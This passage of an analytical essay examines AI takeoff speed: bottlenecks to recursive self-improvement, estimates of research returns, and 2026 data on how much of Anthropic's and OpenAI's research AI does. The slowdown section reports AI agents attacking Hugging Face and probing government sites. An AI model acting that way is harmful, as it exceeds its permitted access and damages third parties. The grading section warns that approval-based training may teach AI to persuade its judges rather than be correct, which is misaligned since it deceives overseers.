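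Genewein and colleagues also treat large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The other three are more computing power, new types of AI, and recursive improvement, and several of the four could happen at once. Their collectives would consist of systems that are already general, which Drexler's route does not require.

Drexler's proposal weakens the objection considerably but doesn't remove it. Somebody has to divide a new problem into parts, hand each part to the right service and notice when the results don't fit together. Managers do this in a company, and it may be the most general skill of all. Goldfeder and colleagues, who also want to combine specialists where necessary, say that the coordination needs to be "engineered rather than assumed". If people have to coordinate the services, their speed limits the whole system, as it did with the older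 tools.

### The uneven profile

Whether general ability comes from one model or many, its parts will not all reach human level together. A toy case shows what this means for the transition to superintelligence. Suppose that there are ten skills, that one crosses the human level each year, and that each then doubles every year. If AGI requires all ten, it arrives in year 10, when the last skill crosses. By then the ten skills stand at

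$$512,\ 256,\ 128,\ 64,\ 32,\ 16,\ 8,\ 4,\ 2 \text{ and } 1$$

times the human level. The first has doubled nine times, and only the last is "human-level" in any real sense.

How long superintelligence takes after that depends on how many skills it requires. Suppose that a skill counts as far beyond human when it reaches eight times the human level, three years after crossing:

| Standard for superintelligence | Year reached | Time from AGI |
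|---|---|---|
| Five of the ten skills | 8 | 2 years before |
| Nine of the ten | 12 | 2 years after |
| All ten | 13 | 3 years after |

Superintelligence comes before AGI by the first standard. By the last, the nine skills that are already ahead make no difference, because the tenth still has to improve just as much. An uneven profile makes the first AGI more powerful than the term suggests, but it doesn't shorten takeoff as measured by the last standard.

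The toy model depends on several assumptions that may be false. It assumes that every skill can be measured in units that make "512 times human level" meaningful, which works for calculating speed but not for noughts and crosses. It also assumes that skills keep doubling every year. In chess, the top programs gained about 47 rating points a year after passing people. At that pace, they would lead by about 420 points after nine years, scoring roughly eleven points for each one scored by the best human, which is a big lead but far below 512 times. Finally, the model assumes that skills pass human level at even intervals. If the last skill took until year 30, the first would by then have doubled 29 times, to more than 500 million times the human level, unless it had reached some limit.

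AI Impacts accepts the basic effect but doubts it would cause a sudden change. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to replace drivers, they might be far better than people at noticing bicycles. But the same thing should happen whenever one technology replaces another, and large jumps are rare. People can also use a machine's better skills before it replaces them completely. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so cars won't suddenly get better at finding their way when computers take over the steering. In the toy case, people could use the AI's nine good skills in year 9 and supply the tenth themselves.

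As AI Impacts notes, this doesn't work for every skill. A computer that reacts in a millisecond but can't drive safely can't make a human driver react faster. Speed is AI's main advantage in many kinds of mental work, and that advantage is lost as long as a person has to supply the missing skill. The tenth skill could then have a much bigger effect than the ninth, even if AI doesn't improve at it any faster.

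It therefore matters which skill reaches human level last. In an April 2026 interview, Hassabis named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Vinyals's list of what is missing also includes learning from experience, which Goldfeder and colleagues would use to measure progress. A system that could learn from experience could use that ability to acquire other skills, so the ten skills would no longer improve separately as they do in the toy example, and the weak ones might catch up quickly. But if continual learning comes last because it is the hardest to build, AI could improve at it only slowly even after matching people.

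## What could slow or stop the loop

Even if AI could do every part of AI research as well as people do, the feedback loop might still run slowly. AI researchers would need new ideas, computers to test them on, data to learn from, and a way to tell whether a new system was better than the old one. A shortage of any of these, or a decision to stop, could hold back progress.

### Ideas get harder to find

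Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured this effect for computer chips in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. They found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Sceptics often cite this figure, but it is less discouraging than it sounds. From 1971 to 2014, at one doubling every two years, transistor numbers doubled about 21.5 times. Research effort grew 18-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings. The returns to research, the number of doublings in the technology for each doubling in research effort, were therefore about

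$$r \approx \frac{21.5}{4.2} \approx 5.$$

A loop in which AI does all the research speeds up if $r$, the return to research, is above 1. Ideas about chips got harder to find much more slowly than chips improved, but chips are still an unlikely route to a sudden takeoff because a new generation takes years to design and manufacture. Returns also vary a lot between fields, and Bloom and colleagues found much lower returns for the American economy as a whole.

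The usual response to new ideas getting harder to find is that AI researchers can multiply much faster than human ones. The 18-fold increase in chip researchers took four decades, while Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute for AI grows about tenfold a year. If all of that growth went into running more copies of the same AI researcher, the number of copies would increase 18-fold in about 15 months.

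But extra copies help only with work that AI can already do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency gains, which give more AI research for the same computing power, separately from capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements in this model, so a huge amount of work on one can't make up for neglecting another. If AI became a million times cheaper to run but still couldn't choose a promising research question, people would have to choose the questions for all the copies.

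### Measuring the returns in AI software

To estimate $r$ for AI software, researchers compare how fast the software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both grow exponentially, $r$ is the ratio of the two growth rates. The result is very sensitive to the data. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that AI algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year. The table shows what these would imply for two assumed rates of growth in research effort:

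| Yearly gain in efficiency | $r$ if research effort doubles each year | $r$ if research effort quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Sixfold | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Epoch AI's article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability is on values above 1, but the ranges are wide and extend below 1. The article also warns that the available measures of research effort and progress are both very imperfect.

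AI companies have bought more computers while hiring more researchers. If some of the progress came from running more experiments on those computers, an estimate that attributes all of it to the researchers will overstate how much progress the loop could make with a fixed number of chips.

This uncertainty makes a big difference to the length of a takeoff. If efficiency triples each year, it doubles about every 7.6 months. Suppose that AI takes over all software research, that twice as many researchers work twice as fast, and that superintelligence requires software a thousand times as efficient. The growth equation then gives these times:

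| $r$ | If the loop starts at today's pace | If it starts at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 645 years | 65 years |
| 0.8 | 16 years | 19 months |
| 1.2 | 4 years | 5 months |
| 2 | 25 months | 2.5 months |

The thousandfold requirement is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure. But the data are consistent with values of $r$ that give a takeoff lasting anywhere from months to centuries.

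*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) covers other sectors as well as software. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The economy as a whole could therefore accelerate even if software research alone would slow down.

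Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% of research automated elsewhere, growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. The result is striking even if growth could never actually become infinite, because it would be extremely fast well before then. But the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, and the disputed question is how soon AI could do the last few tasks. They conclude that bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

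### Dividing the work among many copies

A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods. But two research teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that growth models take too little account of this. Most allow for some duplication of effort, but they assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

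His example is a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and each round depends on the results of the last. Better tools would raise this limit. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, engineers could test many changes at once.

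Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". He describes three possible outcomes once AI does all the research:

- If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models are right.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

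Trammell expects a large one-off gain in coordination when AI takes over from people, because copies of an AI can share what they know directly. But today's copies also have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. In time, developers may be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

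Researchers should be able to measure this limit. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. He says researchers have barely begun to study the question.

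### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of chips. If chips are scarce, extra researchers may spend their time waiting to use them. But they might also find ways to learn more from fewer experiments.

Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, thinking and computing power are substitutes, so careful planning can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress. Suppose that the two start out equally important and that the number of chips never changes. More thinking then increases effective research effort by these factors:

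| Increase in thinking | $\sigma=0$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000-fold | 1 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

At $\sigma=0.5$, even infinitely many researchers could only double the effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate $\sigma$ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If thinking and computing power are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more computing power per employee. Their estimate of $\sigma$ is roughly the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing.

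The first estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, which makes thinking and experiments strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. Those models have grown enormously, so each experiment now takes far more computing power than it used to. This assumption gave a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

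The two estimates differ because the price of a calculation fell relative to pay, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. When buyers spend a larger share on something that is getting cheaper, they are probably using it to replace something else, but if it is getting more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

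Whether a loop on fixed chips can explode depends on which estimate of $\sigma$ is right. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the loop can explode as long as $r$ is also above 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, it can explode only if each software improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers could have caused an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

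Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power that companies use for research. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, so the second estimate depends on how the number of employees changed with relative prices.

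The first estimate also depends heavily on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing. When they used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, though they describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar.

Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop depends partly on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would take. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change whether the loop explodes. But if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small tests, the shortage would matter less and less. Better data would help settle the question, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials. For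 example, a company could give some teams more computing power and others more AI assistance, then compare their progress.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If this continues, both could keep getting faster on the same chips. This is a good reply if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability, but it is weaker if they have to experiment on near-frontier models. As Whitfill and Wu point out, better algorithms increase the effective size of the frontier model by the same proportion as they improve efficiency, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays the same.

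### Experiments take time

More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't necessarily make each one shorter, because some calculations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Trammell notes that shortening such a sequence takes new technology, such as faster chips.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates how far intelligence can compensate for slow tests. A more intelligent agent in his simulation is better at choosing which hypothesis to test, but each test takes as long as it would for anyone else. Suppose that a share $p$ of the hypotheses is any good. An agent goes straight to a good one with probability $b$ and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of success on each test is

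$$b+(1-b)p.$$

If one hypothesis in ten is good, an agent with $b=0.9$ succeeds 91% of the time and one with $b=0.1$ succeeds 19% of the time, so the better agent is 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as good hypotheses get rarer, but never exceeds ninefold. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis took 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, and 9.4 when each test took one.

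These limits follow largely from Luuk's assumptions. A better scientist might design a quicker test or run several at once. He also accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital fields, which include most of the software loop.

Even so, software research has some slow steps. If training a new model takes at least three months and each model makes software twice as efficient, a thousandfold gain takes at least two and a half years, however clever the researchers are. If each model brings a tenfold gain instead, it takes at least nine months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes from a mathematical model that, once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly AI can improve itself. In the model, the growing difficulty of research can later end the acceleration.

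### Data and grading

Developers may run out of good human writing to train language models on. Genewein and colleagues think developers might overcome this fairly smoothly by training AI on its own experience, in simulations and in the real world. Ord is concerned about knowledge that people have never written down and perhaps couldn't put into words, such as how an experienced nurse can tell that a patient is getting worse. An AI might be very intelligent and still lack the data to learn some of these skills.

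Practice can replace human examples only if something can distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from problems whose answers a computer can check. The AI attempts such a problem many times, and the training software reinforces the attempts that succeed. The checker can be far less capable than the AI it grades. A simple program can check every step of a formal proof that no living mathematician could have found, and anyone with a stopwatch can tell which of two programs is faster.

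Many other kinds of work have no such test. If an AI proposes an economic strategy or a ten-year research programme, people have to judge whether it is any good. Once AI is better than its judges at this work, training it on their approval may mainly teach it to convince them. In debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones, which makes this a serious concern.

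Ord thinks AI may stop improving in such areas even with unlimited effective compute. AI systems could help people grade, for instance by pointing out mistakes in each other's work, but someone then has to decide which criticisms are right. Graders could also wait to see how a plan turns out, but this takes ten years for a ten-year programme.

AI research includes some work that is easy to measure and some that is hard to grade. Training efficiency is easy to measure, so the loop might keep improving it long after progress has stalled on skills that are hard to grade. AI's abilities would then become more uneven, which would delay superintelligence under any definition that requires far superhuman ability in virtually every domain.

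Small improvements also take many tests to confirm. If a model passes 90% of 100 test tasks, the typical sampling error is three percentage points, so a gain of one point is too small to distinguish from chance. Reducing the error to 0.3 points takes 10,000 tasks. That requires little computing if the tasks are short sums, but far more if each is a project that takes an AI several days.

### Chips, energy and money

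Hardware limits matter less for a loop that relies on software alone. But if the software gains run out early, or if more thinking achieves little without more computing power, progress depends on how quickly companies can build chip factories and power stations, and on who pays for them.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Growth like this can't last long. At that rate, spending of $500 billion this year would rise to about $49 trillion in five years, around 40% of what the world economy now produces in a year. Electricity is a similar problem. If a dollar's worth of chips keeps using about the same power, a company that needs one gigawatt now would need nearly 100 gigawatts by then, almost twice Germany's average electricity consumption.

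If spending stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at current rates, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, compared with about elevenfold now. A thousandfold increase would take about 4.6 years instead of 2.9, so the delay would be short if superintelligence is fairly close to human-level AI in effective compute. If superintelligence requires ten billion times as much, the delay would be about six years. Genewein and colleagues think current investment in energy and large data centres makes it credible that effective compute will keep growing tenfold a year until at least the end of the decade.

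Physical limits matter more in fields that need laboratories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses American data in which labour makes up around 70% of research spending, and it assumes that thinking and physical inputs combine with $\sigma = 1$. On this assumption, a thousand times as much thinking with the same laboratories increases research effort by a factor of

$$1000^{0.7} \approx 126.$$

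Without more laboratories, growth would accelerate only if $r$ exceeded $1/0.7$, or about 1.4, rather than 1. The 70% figure is only a rough guide, because human labour includes physical work, which AI that can only think wouldn't replace.

### Deliberate slowdown

Chalmers thought active prevention was one of the few things that could stop an intelligence explosion even if his argument was otherwise correct. In 2026 some companies slowed down, though only for their own reasons and mostly for short periods. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI announced a broader pause of its most capable models' training. As of early October 2026, OpenAI says it will resume training only when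 it is confident it has additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. It has also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

A two-week pause makes little difference when software efficiency doubles every seven or eight months. If it doubled every 11 days, the same pause would hold back more than one doubling. So even short pauses could matter a lot in a fast takeoff, if people agreed to them in time.

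A pause at one company may slow its rivals, though it doesn't stop them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that when AI companies learn from each other's improvements, the industry as a whole can have a self-amplifying loop even if no single company has one. Suppose there are three companies, and each unit of progress at one leads to 0.6 further units there and 0.3 at each of the other two. Each unit then leads to 1.2 more in total, so the loop amplifies itself. If one company stops, the total for the remaining two falls to 0.9, and the effect gradually dies out. These numbers are invented. A company that pauses might also still publish or leak enough to keep the loop going.

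Governments could also set general rules. Ord mentions limits on how much AI's abilities may increase each month, and compulsory pauses when they reach certain levels. He suggests that companies might have to report how long each round of improvement takes, because this strongly affects the speed of an explosion.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses several of these obstacles to argue against the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom don't provide it. He gives reasons to expect a slowdown: ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical resources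 are limited, and large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in ability.

Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, is a strong assumption. They add that growth in natural systems usually levels off long before it could become infinite.

However, long acceleration has at least one precedent, which makes it seem less extraordinary. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that human population growth sped up over the last million years, with the growth rate roughly proportional to the number of people alive. But this acceleration took hundreds of thousands of years, and population growth has slowed since the 1960s, so the example also supports Thorstad's view that such growth eventually stops.

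His point about modest gains depends partly on how we measure ability. Chess programs have improved by a fairly steady number of Elo points a year while computing power grew exponentially, which looks like strongly diminishing returns. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. A gain of 47 points a year, the rate of the top programs after they passed people, multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by

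$$10^{47/400} \approx 1.31$$

each year, or about fifteenfold in a decade. The same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Without an agreed scale for intelligence, we can't say in general whether it grows more slowly than computing power.

In the model of Davidson and colleagues, growth can still be explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough, but nobody has shown that it will. Trammell expects that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he considers the usual evidence for this incomplete, a criticism similar to Thorstad's.

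Thorstad is right that his opponents need more evidence for a long acceleration, but claim C, that human-level AI will quickly become superintelligent, may not require one. With an $r$ of 0.8, growth never accelerates, yet a loop that starts at ten times today's pace makes software a thousand times as efficient in 19 months. His reasons still count against this scenario, because bottlenecks could prevent such a fast start, and a thousandfold gain might not be enough to produce superintelligence. But to predict a slow takeoff confidently, someone would have to show that the obstacles become serious early.

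### How much the frictions matter

*From AGI to ASI* lists frictions that could slow progress on its four routes to superintelligence, one of which is recursive improvement. An obstacle on one route needn't block the others. A shortage of human writing, for example, would be a bigger problem for developers who only make today's models larger than for those who find a way for models to learn from less data.

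Genewein and colleagues leave it to further research to determine whether the frictions will be negligible or substantial. AI has only just begun to automate AI research, so nobody knows at what point the frictions will start to matter. Progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, or current methods might reach their limits by then. Genewein and colleagues recommend measuring both the frictions and how much of AI research AI is already doing, which they think could greatly improve forecasts with fairly modest effort.

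## What AI adds to AI research so far, and what forecasters expect

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI does, and an outside group spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how fast its models were improving. The figures range from less than twofold to more than fiftyfold. They mostly don't contradict each other, because some measure how much code people produce, others measure how long an AI takes on a task, and only a few measure how fast the models improve. Those few are the most relevant to whether the feedback loop has started.

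### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

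Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. Some of the extra code was also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them, but Claude didn't save Anthropic that time, because nobody was going to do the work by hand.

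In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams about its model Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with it as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. People seem to be bad at judging how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect.

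METR (2026) similarly objected in its May review of an Anthropic risk report that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. By October, Anthropic staff were claiming in informal polls that the best internal model made them around twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

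Tests with a fixed goal are harder to dispute. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

On this task, AI went from below a skilled person to far above one in less than a year. But the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with. Anthropic's engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code that trains its largest models, so Claude is unlikely to make that code 52 times as fast. Anthropic says the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure.

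Anthropic also tried a more open-ended problem, whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored each solution by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own result and the strong model's result when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed all their experiments themselves, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000.

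This is better evidence of research ability than the training-code task, because the agents had to come up with hypotheses. But people chose the problem and wrote the rules for the score the agents were trying to improve. The solution also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so a result can score well without speeding up progress on the models a company cares about.

Anthropic has some evidence on how well AI chooses what to do next, which many people consider the most human part of research. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed other models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. The figure for the best model of November 2025 was 51%.

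Anthropic had picked moments when the person did badly, which favours AI. In 127 moments when the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So a researcher who always followed the AI's advice would often replace a good idea with a worse one. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more meaningful because both models faced the same selected cases, but an AI graded both.

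### How much of the work Claude leads

In September Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, an attempt to measure AI's role in its research as a whole. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index grades work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

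By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and worked at AL3 or above on more than 90% of it. Anthropic found no area where Claude had reached AL5.

Anthropic used internal documents and Slack messages to estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work, up from 1% six months earlier. It acknowledges that AI companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to grade AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Grading errors alone probably can't explain such a large rise, but different categories or a stricter grader could easily have produced a different number.

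The index doesn't tell us how much faster research goes. Suppose, with speeds invented for illustration, that 26% of the work now goes ten times as fast, another 64% goes twice as fast, and the last 10% goes at the old speed. If these shares refer to the time the work used to take, research as a whole goes

$$\frac{1}{0.26/10 + 0.64/2 + 0.10} \approx 2.2$$

times as fast. Making the AI-led part instantaneous would raise this only to about 2.4. Most of the remaining time goes on work that people still closely direct, so the next large gain would have to come from there.

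### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern by that month. It uses "intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people.

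An hour of an agent's work may achieve less than an hour of a researcher's, because agents can spend hours on something useless. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise says that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

The agents also needed a lot of help. Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for this, because it requires only that the system work under human direction. A system that needs correcting partway through a day's work is still useful, but it can't run a research programme unsupervised.

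OpenAI also sorted what its agents wrote by type of work. Every category grew between January and August, especially help with technical problems and monitoring of training runs. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents did.

### Why the figures diverge

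AI can increase code output far more than it speeds up progress. Suppose a project takes ten days: four to write the code, four to run an experiment, and two to decide what to try and what the result means. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 days, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. While the experiment runs, though, the researcher can have agents write code for several less important projects. The number of lines of code could then go up tenfold, even though the main project goes only 1.6 times as fast.

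Anthropic found that people couldn't review code quickly enough once Claude was producing more of it, and that staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025, but it had also acquired much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for agent use, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of people's time.

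OpenAI says it restricted work on its new model, Astra, in August for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of chips used for models of that class fell by a further 59%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop. This suggests that researchers had plenty of experiments waiting for chips, as one would expect if computing power limits research, though they may just have given the chips to projects that mattered less.

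A real increase in research speed doesn't translate directly into faster model improvement, because models also get better when companies train them on more chips, which faster research doesn't by itself supply. To find out how much AI has sped up overall progress, researchers have to measure the models themselves.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR worked on its estimate of Anthropic's progress between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

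METR measured improvement using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement is close to this but more cautious. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain.

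These two estimates together imply that AI multiplied the pace by less than 1.9. If the old pace was 1, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI the pace would have been about 1.18, so AI made progress about

$$\frac{1.9}{1.18} \approx 1.6$$

times as fast. The effect on research itself could be larger. Suppose that half of the old progress came from more computing power and half from better methods, and that the first half hasn't changed. Better methods must then have gone from contributing 0.5 to contributing 1.4. Without AI they would have contributed 0.68, so AI has made this part of progress about 2.1 times as fast. That is well below what staff claimed in polls, but it is still a large effect for tools that hardly existed two years earlier.

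The 1.9 figure is uncertain for several reasons. When METR included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also thinks that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

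The result also depends on models that outsiders can't use. In the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's own estimate, published with the model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it added newer, unreleased models.

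Another METR measure shows less sign of a change. It estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *When AI builds itself* puts Anthropic's best models at about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. The time doubled about 4.5 times in the first year and three times in the second, so growth slowed even though Claude wrote far more of the company's code in the second year. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the second year ended before most of the period that METR examined at Anthropic. But anyone who credits AI with the recent acceleration has to explain why progress was so fast before AI did much of the work.

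This measure may not help much longer. Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least sixteen hours, about as long as METR's tests can reliably measure. In a METR update from late November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the missing evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development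 Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had several reasons to care how people read the findings.

Still, this is the best evidence so far that the loop has started. METR had access no outsider had had before, and its conclusion surprised its own staff. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much progress was accelerating.

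### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" AI-driven acceleration of progress. In July Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross that threshold and was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. In its August risk report, Anthropic still didn't believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its document on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the company put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi.

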